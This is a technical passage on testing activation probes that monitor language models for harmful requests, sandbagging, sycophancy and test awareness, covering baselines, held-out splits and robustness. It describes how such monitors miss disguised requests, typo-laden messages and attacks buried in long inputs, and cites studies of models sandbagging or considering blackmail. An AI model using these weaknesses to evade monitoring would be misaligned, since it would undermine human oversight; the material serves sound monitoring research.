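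- Keep the signs but shuffle the order of the daily changes. The start and end points stay fixed, so this tests whether a bend in the curve really coincides with an event such as a software release.

We can check whether a component is stable by running PCA on half of the conversations and measuring the variance along that component in the other half. In the pure-noise example, PC1 has a variance of 2.69 in the data used to find it but only 1 in new data, a much larger drop than for a real component.

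Comparing components one by one can be misleading when two have almost equal eigenvalues, because a small change in the data can swap or mix them. Comparing the whole space spanned by the first k components is safer. The FlowLens comparison uses only the third component, so some of the drop in cosine could come from such mixing.

Random halves of the same data share the same customers, templates and topics, so the axes should also be recomputed with one whole group left out at a time. When Nghiem and colleagues did this with their training datasets, the main axis barely moved, with cosines of at least 0.98. The axis varied more between models. The cosine between the shared axis and each model's own was 0.96 for Gemma but 0.81 for Qwen, an angle of about 36°.

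## Checking that the score tracks the intended property

A probe's direction can be stable and separate new examples perfectly, yet depend on something its builder didn't intend. One engineer trained a probe to detect whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it. A tag in the system prompt marked the monitored conversations and allowed the model to infer that it was being monitored. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but fell to 0.50 when the engineer deleted the tag. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length barely changed the AUROC.

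So the probe depended entirely on the tag. That doesn't quite prove that it missed the model's beliefs. If the tag is the model's only evidence of monitoring, deleting it removes the belief too, and even a perfect probe would fall to 0.50. Two other edits are more informative. If the probe tracks the belief, its score should stay high when the same fact is stated in different words, and low when the tag appears somewhere irrelevant, such as in a quoted manual.

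### Random labels

The easiest check is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and score held-out examples. The AUROC should be about 0.5. A higher value suggests a mistake in the procedure, such as using the test data to choose the layer.

Shuffling the labels can't expose a confound, though. With the AdvBench prompts, it would break the labels' link to the final full stops as well as to harm, so a probe that detects only punctuation would still pass.

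Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder test, the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels on new sentences only by recognising the word and having memorised its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for predicting parts of speech (45 tags) from ELMo, an early language model:

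| Probe and activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise nearly everything. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

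Other researchers dispute what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks bear little resemblance to language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

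For a monitor, the useful control usually involves groups of conversations instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from activations at different positions. Success rates differed between positions, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control shuffled labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. An operator can likewise shuffle labels within each customer, prompt template or topic.

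### Untrained copies and input embeddings

Hewitt and Liang also tested a part-of-speech probe on a network with random weights that took ELMo's word vectors as input (the last row of their table). The network had learned nothing about how words combine, but the probe was nearly as accurate as one on ELMo's second layer. Words remain recognisable after random mixing, and the word alone is often enough to determine its part of speech.

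The control task suggests that the second layer contributed something the two accuracies alone don't show, since word identity was much harder to recover from that layer. Therefore, if a probe scores the same on a trained model and an untrained copy, recognising words may be enough for the task, but the equal scores don't prove that the probe on the trained model works that way.

The embedding layer gives a similar control without a second network. Before the first layer, each token's vector depends only on that token, so a probe on the average of these vectors can use word choice but not context. *Represented but misread* (2026), which looks for information about a text's authorship, compares its probes with this baseline. It also fits classifiers on short sequences of characters, on single words and word pairs, and on 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation. If any of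 these baselines performs as well as a probe at layer 40, there is no evidence yet that the model's computation added anything.

### Prompt length and format

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for a direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that distinguishes tests from real use. They compared their chosen probe with simple alternatives on the same texts:

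| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

Length clearly doesn't explain the result. The gap is somewhat inflated, because Nguyen and colleagues picked the probe's layer out of 80 by its AUROC on this same dataset. They also noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, which a count of special characters captures only roughly.

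*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines whether probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detect that a prompt is a test or only that it is formatted like a benchmark. Context and format normally go together because benchmarks tend to share a layout that ordinary requests lack. The study separates them by rewriting prompts to cover all four combinations of context and format, with matched lengths. A probe for context should score a casually worded test high and a real request in benchmark format low. The study concludes that without such a control, a probe's accuracy may reflect layout, and oversight based on that accuracy may overestimate how well models recognise tests.

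To match lengths, the engineer sorts prompts into length bins and keeps equal numbers of both classes in each bin, which brings the AUROC of length close to 0.5. Matched pairs control for more than length, but their wording can still reveal the class. In the 16 pairs from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the test version may mention a benchmark, so a probe could detect those words rather than whether the model is being tested.

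### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline tests for many surface clues at once. The usual simple version is a logistic regression that predicts the label from TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained one on responses to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Word counts alone gave most of the performance of activation probes. For Gemma-3-12B-IT, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and probes added only 0.01 to 0.03. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reached 0.88 and 0.84, and probes added 0.03 to 0.08.

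The baseline needs to receive everything the model had processed when the probe read its activations. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly when they used activations from before the model's written reasoning, but by a wide margin when they used activations from after it. The classifier's input was only the prompt, while the later activations also reflected the reasoning, which may have stated the decision outright. Giving the classifier the reasoning too would show how much of the later probes' advantage came from the activations.

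*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) is stricter. It cuts off the text inputs at the same character as the activations and uses the same data splits and fitting procedure for both. Its two baselines use a strong commercial embedding model with 3,072 dimensions, one embedding the whole text and the other averaging embeddings over chunks. Activations have to outperform both by a statistically significant margin. The paper notes that even then, a better text-based method might still find the information in the text.

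### When the text gives the behaviour away

Researchers often produce examples of bad behaviour by asking the model for it. To study sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, they may put an instruction to underperform in the system prompt. A probe can then score well by detecting the instruction instead of the sandbagging. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, including system prompts and written reasoning. This lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points across its sandbagging, sycophancy and bias settings.

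The study also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. This is stronger evidence than deleting the tag in the monitoring-awareness case, because the behaviour remains when the text no longer reveals it. Some of the drop could come from the extra training, which may have changed how the models represent the behaviour.

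Filtering a token's activation out of the average is a weak test, because later tokens have already attended to that token and may carry its information. Deleting the token and rerunning the model removes its influence completely, but may also change what the model does, so the engineer has to check that the original behaviour still occurs.

### Reading the situation instead of the action

Some monitors are meant to warn of a harmful action before the model takes it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) tested this with a different method in each of three models.

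Researchers prefilled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reply with the start of an unsafe answer and probed the activations at the last prefilled token. Probing these activations identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always predicting the more common outcome.

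A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.8 by recognising only the domain. Suppose two domains are equally common, and the model continues unsafely 80% of the time in the first and 20% in the second. The probe gives every case in the first domain the same high score and every case in the second the same low score. If we draw one unsafe and one safe case at random, the probability that the unsafe case comes from the first domain and the safe case from the second is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability that both come from the same domain, and so tie, is 0.32. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Within either domain, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5, so reporting AUROC separately for each domain exposes the problem.

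The second test used the direction that separates a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from its base version. This direction distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 1.000 but gave no warning of what the model would do. The score never crossed its threshold in 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, or in 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe reply.

Fomin and colleagues measured emotion-related directions in Gemma-3-27B-IT in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. They compared two versions with the same opening and found indistinguishable activations until the first word that differed. This must be true of any model that processes text from left to right, because identical text produces identical activations, so a warning can be based only on what is already in the context.

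### Output confidence and activation norm

A probe can also duplicate information already in the model's output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) examines how well activations predict a model's errors once output confidence (the probability of the most likely next token) and the activation norm are known. It measures error as the loss for each token, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

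Low confidence usually goes with high loss, so a probe could predict loss just by tracking confidence. Partial correlation removes this route. Carmichael calculates it in three steps:

1. Replace every probe score, loss, confidence and norm by its rank among all tokens.
2. Fit the probe ranks as a weighted sum of the confidence and norm ranks plus a constant, and keep the residuals, the part the fit fails to explain. Do the same for the loss ranks.
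3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

With a single control z, the result for a probe score x and a loss y is

r(x,y given z) = [r(x,y) − r(x,z)·r(y,z)] / √{[1 − r(x,z)²][1 − r(y,z)²]}

Suppose the probe correlates at 0.5 with loss and −0.6 with confidence, and loss correlates at −0.7 with confidence. Confidence alone would produce a correlation of 0.42 between the probe and loss. The numerator of the partial correlation is therefore 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08. The denominator is 0.57, so the partial correlation is 0.14.

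Carmichael also removed the two controls from the training labels. A regression predicted each token's loss from confidence and norm, and a linear probe learned whether the actual loss was higher than predicted. The table shows the probe's correlation with loss under different controls:

| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
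| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

In GPT-2, controlling for confidence alone lowers the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, and adding the norm changes nothing. Across 14 models, the two controls reduced the correlation by an average of 60.3% (range 43.8% to 75.8%). These percentages measure the fall in the coefficient, not a share of the information. They may also understate the overlap, because entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is available from the output too. Including entropy brings the reduction in Qwen to 84%.

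In GPT-2, the real probe had a partial correlation of 0.292, compared with an average of 0.014 for probes trained on shuffled labels, so some signal remained after the controls. Controlling for the predictions of a small neural network trained to predict loss from the last layer's activations removed about half of the signal at layer 8, leaving a partial correlation of 0.140. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to PC1, with a cosine of 0.002, so a plot of the leading components would probably not have shown the signal.

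How much survives depends heavily on the model. Pythia is a family of research models that share training data and most other settings. Three of its models have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and they had partial correlations of 0.100 to 0.106. The other six had 0.208 to 0.382. Carmichael followed two models of equal width through training. Pythia-1B has 16 layers and 8 heads, and Pythia-1.4B has 24 and 16:

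| Training step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 0.106 |

The larger model had the signal early and lost it, although it ended up better at predicting text. Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether training preserves the signal, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The 1.4B model recovered at step 64,000 before falling again, so the final value may depend partly on when training stopped. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B share the same layer count, head count and width, but scored 0.313 and 0.093. A safer conclusion is that each model needs its own measurement, even within a family.

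The practical benefit was small. Carmichael counted tokens with above-median loss as errors and flagged the 20% of tokens with the highest probe scores. In GPT-2, the probe caught some errors that a confidence monitor with the same flag rate missed, and these made up 14.9% of all errors. Flagging tokens at random would give 13.0%, because many of them would be tokens the confidence monitor didn't flag. On three question-answering tests, the probe's figure was 10.9% to 13.4% in seven of nine model-test combinations, with no random baseline for comparison. For confident false answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, AUROC was 0.499 to 0.568, close to chance.

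### Can activations hold more than the text?

In a sense, no activation probe can beat the best possible text monitor. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the argument in a few lines. Let O be everything the model has processed so far, A its activations and Y the outcome to predict. A trained model computes its activations from its input, so A = f(O). Any monitor g that uses activations is then also a monitor of the text, because g(A) = g(f(O)). In the notation of information theory,

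I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that once O is known, A gives no further information about Y. If the model picks its next words at random, neither the text nor the activations contain the outcome of that draw.

The argument holds only if O is complete. A monitor that has no access to the system prompt or a tool's output may get information about them from activations. The argument also fails if something alters the activations directly. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) added a fixed vector with a random sign to Qwen3-14B's residual stream, and their monitor could identify the sign, which no text classifier could have done (*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*).

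More importantly, the best possible text monitor may be impractical. One way to build it would be to run a copy of the monitored model on the text and read its activations. A probe reads activations the monitored model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. Gao found that copying one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model added 0.067% to the running time for batches of eight requests and had no measurable effect on single requests. Probes may also need fewer labels, since the model has already learned useful features. Tyagi and Heimersheim report that probes can be reliable with only a handful of positive examples. Showing an advantage over text monitors, however, requires training both kinds of monitor on increasing numbers of examples and comparing their learning curves.

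Oldfield and colleagues estimated how much depends on the original computation. They asked four Qwen and Gemma models to judge whether people had behaved wrongly in everyday conflicts, and trained monitors to detect when a user's hint had changed the answer. These monitors were more flexible than linear probes: small sets of added weights that could draw on the model's stored state at every layer. Some monitors used the original run. Others used the same model's activations after the researchers had changed the formatting, system prompt or wording:

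| Monitor's input | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same text, different formatting | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same text, added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.87–0.91 |
| Gap between the scores of the two possible answers | 0.92–0.96 |

Across all the tests, the original run improved on the best altered version by at most 0.014. The method in the last row uses only the model's scores for its two answers, without any hidden activations, and still does better than the paraphrase monitors. The original run helped more on cases where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. These cases make up little of an average, but they matter to an operator because the meaning of the text is a poor guide to what the model did in them.

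### Adding activations to the best baseline

A probe with a lower AUROC than a text classifier can still improve monitoring when the two are combined, if it makes different mistakes. Suppose text scores for the two classes form bell curves 1.8 standard deviations apart, for an AUROC of 0.90, and probe scores form curves 1.2 apart, for an AUROC of 0.80. If their errors are independent, the best combination separates the classes by √(1.8² + 1.2²) = 2.16 standard deviations and has an AUROC of 0.94. If the probe only repeats part of the text signal with added noise, combining them leaves the AUROC at 0.90.

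The fair test is therefore to add the activations to the best text-only baseline and measure the improvement on the same cases. *Conditional probing* (2021) expresses this as

gain = performance of [B, h] − performance of [B, 0]

where B holds the baseline's features and h is the activation. The second classifier gets zeros in place of the activation, so both have the same form. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) suggests dividing such a gain by the room for improvement. If the baseline explains 50% of the variation in some quantity, the complete input could explain 70%, and adding activations reaches 60%, they have supplied half of what was missing. For a property such as harm, however, that upper limit is hard to know.

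Gao ran this comparison on several tasks. The table shows three of them, with detection rates at thresholds meant to keep false alarms at or below 5%:

| Task | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, with activations | Detection, baseline | Detection, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes messages | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
| Predicting refusals | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| Predicting whether an agent obeys injected instructions | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5% | 3% |

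On the first two tasks, activations helped much more at the threshold than you would expect from the AUROCs. The 95% interval for the improvement in detection was 15 to 43 percentage points for high-stakes messages and 8 to 14 for refusals. On the agent task, the baseline caught two of 38 cases and the combination caught one.

The largest gain was on high-stakes messages, where the baseline was weakest because it used only words. On the other two tasks, the baseline also included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model that read the same text. A language model might have closed much of the gap on high-stakes messages too. On McKenzie and colleagues' test data for high-stakes conversations, the best language-model monitor detected more cases than the best probe at 1% FPR.

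Other comparisons have had mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite studies in which probes matched or beat monitors that read text, for example at detecting dishonest answers to unsafe requests. They also cite one in which access to model internals did not help an auditing agent. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found the same problem outside language models. A probe on a driving planner's internal state predicted large errors with an AUROC of 0.868. Predictions from the vehicle's motion, driving command and planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal state did not clearly improve them.

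Differences this small need a paired comparison, in which both monitors score the same conversations. The confidence interval for the gain should come from repeatedly resampling whole conversations and recalculating the gain each time. Resampling individual tokens or repeated attempts at one task would make the interval too narrow, because they are not independent.

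## Testing a probe on inputs unlike its training data

A probe can beat every text-only baseline on test examples from the same datasets as its training examples and still fail on new traffic. Most published scores come from this kind of test. An operator needs to know how the probe handles users, topics and formats absent from the training data, so the test has to use whole categories of input that were held out of training.

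### Why a random split overstates performance

A random split puts, say, 80% of the examples in the training set and the rest in the test set, so both sets contain text from every collection. A probe that recognises a harmful collection by its style, such as AdvBench's final full stops, therefore also scores well on the test set.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, two of which were similar enough to merge. Six of the resulting 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A linear probe read the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the final token of the user's message. Fomin trained it 17 times, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it:

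| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random five-fold split | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of datasets used in training | 0.997 |
| Datasets left out of training | 0.912 |

Using the official test sets didn't avoid this problem because they came from the same sources as the training data. On three other models, the gap between the random split and the left-out datasets was 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activations 89% of the time, so the probes could have used this shortcut, although Fomin doesn't claim that it caused the whole gap. Some of the gap may also come from ranking the scores of 17 separately trained probes together, since their scales may differ.

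The number of datasets limits how precise such a test can be. The 95% interval for the 0.912 is 0.911 to 0.915, but it is based on the number of prompts, not the number of datasets. Accuracy on the left-out datasets ranged from 43% to almost 100%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. With 17 datasets, the standard error of the average accuracy is therefore 16/√17, or about 4 points, compared with 0.1 points if the prompts are treated as independent. Results for one dataset also don't carry over between models. The probe caught 98.9% of the prompts in one left-out dataset on Llama-3.1-8B and none of them on Qwen-3.5-2B.

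### Choosing what to hold out

The remedy is to assign whole groups of examples to either training or testing. Useful groups include:

- **Source:** leave out each dataset, customer or text generator in turn.
- **Topic:** train on medical and financial conversations, for example, and test on legal ones.
- **Language:** train on English and test on everything else.
- **Length:** train on short prompts and report results separately for longer and longer ones.
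- **Conversation form:** train on single messages and test on long exchanges, documents or tool outputs.

Each held-out group should contain both classes. A group with only harmful examples gives a detection rate but no false-positive rate, so a probe that flags everything from an unfamiliar source would look perfect. The layer, normalisation statistics and weight penalty also have to be set using only the training groups.

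A group can be as small as the answers to one question. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes to detect false answers and sampled five answers to each factual question. They kept all five on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a probe could have memorised which questions the model gets wrong.

A well-chosen test split can also suggest how to fix a probe. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, probes trained on ordinary data classified more than 94% of real requests in benchmark format as tests, at every layer. Probes learned to distinguish the context when they were trained on pairs that varied format and context separately. A change of language seems to be a milder problem, at least in one case. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden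 States* (2026) reports that probes trained in one of two languages transferred strongly to the other. When the training set was small, the paper's probes did much better on training data than on the strictest held-out set, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew.

None of these splits shows how a probe fares against someone working to defeat it.

### From synthetic messages to real conversations

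Varying the language or length of examples from a single generator is a much weaker test than changing the source. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training messages in four languages, four lengths, four tones and several styles. Probes trained on one variation, such as one language, did about equally well on the others. AUROC exceeded 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages but averaged 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, five of real text and one synthetic.

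GPT-4o generated pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations and wrote a message for each. It also labelled the training and test data, scoring the stakes and its confidence from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues discarded stakes scores from 4 to 7 and labels with low confidence. To check the remaining labels, they annotated 20 examples from each test dataset, with two people per example. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o's high-or-low label 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, a set of provocative prompts that often depend on cultural knowledge, where annotators agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time and with each other 58% of the time.

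This is reasonable evidence that the labels make sense to people. But GPT-4o was the only judge, so the AUROC measures agreement with GPT-4o, and leaving out the ambiguous cases probably raised the score.

The test data differed substantially from the training data. McKenzie and colleagues compared word frequencies using the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a word's frequency in the test data and q its frequency in the training data. The divergence was 0.02 for held-out synthetic messages and 0.82 to 2.50 for the outside datasets. But the size of the divergence predicted performance poorly. Among the outside datasets, Aya Redteaming had the smallest divergence (0.82) and an AUROC of 0.90, while a set of general conversations had a divergence of 1.77 and an AUROC of 0.95.

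On social media posts about mental health, the probe wrongly flagged short remarks without context as high-stakes, such as "What's the schedule?" It also flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, until the researchers removed the word "emergency". The probe missed cases where a routine request was high-stakes because of where the model was running, such as quoting a stock price to a trading firm.

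Adding just 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved the probes, and with a few hundred they outperformed the best prompted language model on the datasets tested. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) concludes from three monitoring targets and 14 test splits that, where no such examples exist, the amount of synthetic data needed depends on coverage rather than on the concept's difficulty. An engineer should therefore list the kinds of conversation the probe will see before generating thousands more examples of the same kind.

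### From short prompts to a million tokens

In the most detailed test under realistic conditions, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attack prompts in training were mostly under 10,000 tokens. The long test prompts surrounded a request with computer code, and the harmless ones among them averaged over 900,000 tokens. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples listed were multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages.

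Each probe's threshold came from separate validation data and minimised a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. The last column of the table gives this weighted error over all the test sets, including some not shown:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged | Weighted error |
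|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 5.35% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
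| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 2.21% |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly every long attack. If a harmful request takes up 200 tokens out of 900,000, it contributes one part in 4,500 to the average. Learned attention weights don't automatically solve this. Suppose the m tokens of the request have attention scores higher by c than those of the n other tokens. Their share of the total weight is

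m·eᶜ / (m·eᶜ + n)

The request gets half of the weight when c = ln(n/m). With 200 harmful and 800 other tokens, c is 1.4. With 900,000 other tokens, it is 8.4, and training only on short prompts does not require a probe to learn such a large gap. Kramár and colleagues' results show that the attention probe misses attacks in long inputs and raises no false alarms on long harmless prompts, although they describe its problem on long inputs as too many false alarms.

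Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution but makes false positives more likely on longer inputs. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the false-positive rate would be 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. MultiMax, which adds up the highest token score from each of several heads, missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them.

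The best compromise was to take an attention-weighted average over each window of 10 tokens and use the highest average. Text outside a window can't dilute its score, and a single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum. This probe did nearly as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, found another probe with a similar weighted error of 2.53%. Its search used errors on some long prompts as feedback, so the result is not purely generalisation from short ones.

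The probes still had difficulty with the change from single-turn to multi-turn conversations. The window-based probe missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26.3% of multi-turn ones. The moving-average probe caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations. The percentages reported for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so they appear to come from only 61 conversations, and small differences between them mean little.

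### Comparing and pairing probes with language models

Kramár and colleagues' main table doesn't support their claim that one of their probes outperformed all the prompted language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had lower weighted errors than every probe, though several probes beat the smaller Flash-Lite, which had an error of 3.71%. The ranking changed when a missed attack had a weight of 1 instead of 5. The best probe then had an error of 0.87%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probes' thresholds could adapt to the new weights, while the language models gave fixed yes-or-no answers. Overall, the best probes came close to the larger models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

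Combining the probe with the language model, Flash, gave the best results. The combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining inputs to Flash. Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. Another setting beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining probes with language models usually beat either alone, although no combination beat their strongest language model.

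The size of these gains is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues caution that their error bars are large and overlap at most settings, so they can't recommend one probe design. They also varied the share of inputs passed on while looking at test results, which may make the best setting look slightly better than it is. The error bars for probes show how much the result would change if the researchers trained from another 100 random starting points and again kept the probe that did best on validation data. The limited number of test examples also makes the probe results uncertain, but only the error bars for language models reflect this.

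### Evidence that disappears before the last token

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested last-token probes trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The test set included the same kind of harmful request inside longer text that disguised it, and XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The table also includes Doda's repair, which models the path of the activations through the prompt:

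| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught, last token | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Disguised requests caught, last token | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe prompts flagged, last token | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Disguised requests caught, path model | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Safe prompts flagged, path model | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

Larger probes didn't reliably help. The original probe compressed each activation to 64 numbers before classifying it. Raising this to 1,024 improved detection of disguised requests by 6 points in Llama but lowered it by 8 in OLMo3.

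Doda then applied the same probe to earlier tokens. In 279 of the 696 missed prompts, software could locate the original request inside the disguise. The probe scored at least one token in each of these requests as harmful, but the score had fallen by the end of the prompt. In Llama, the average score was 0.998 at the request's highest-scoring token and 0.174 at the prompt's last token. On its own, this is weak evidence that the probe had recognised the request, because safe prompts also contain high-scoring tokens. When each prompt was judged by its highest-scoring token, the probe flagged every disguised request and every safe prompt.

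The repair looks at how activations change from token to token. Doda reduced each activation to 64 principal components and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Such a model assumes that each token belongs to one of a few hidden states, here two, each with its own typical activations and its own chance of switching to the other. For a prompt with T tokens and reduced activations z, the score is

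s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

A positive score means the path fits the harmful model better. The threshold came from the plain training prompts, with no disguised examples. The path model caught 236 of the last-token probe's 250 misses in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo3.

These results are promising, but the disguised prompts contain a lot of unusual framing text that the XSTest prompts don't have, so the path model may be detecting the framing. Testing harmless requests inside the same framing would settle this, but the experiments lack this important control. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector, and lists length-controlled tests as future work.

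Ordinary typing errors can also reduce a last-token probe's detection rate. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) made an average of 3.3 small edits per message, mostly near the end, such as typing a neighbouring key or replacing a question mark with a full stop. Detection at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The detection rate of a small neural network applied to the same token fell just as much. Probes that pooled over the whole message lost at most 0.5 points. But when every second word had a typo, attention and maximum pooling lost about 4 points, and a neural network averaged over all tokens lost 17.

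### Adding text before reading the activation

An engineer can also give the model more text to process before the probe reads its activations. David and colleagues added a fixed, generic passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activation at its end. They then discarded the passage so it didn't affect the reply. With a probe trained for this position, typos lowered detection by only 0.6 points. When they instead trained the original probe on messages with typos, the loss was still 3.7 points.

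When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, the extra passage raised average detection at 1% FPR from 38.9% to 47.2% on the seven datasets with both classes. The improved probe still missed, on average, more than half of the malicious prompts from unfamiliar sources, even without typos, and changing the source reduced detection far more than misspelling words did.

Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI made the added text specific to the task. In their method, prompted probing, the model receives a passage followed by an instruction to say whether it contains, for example, violence. A linear probe then reads the activations at the last token before the answer. The instruction makes the model more likely to gather relevant information at that position, and the probe learns from labelled examples how to read it.

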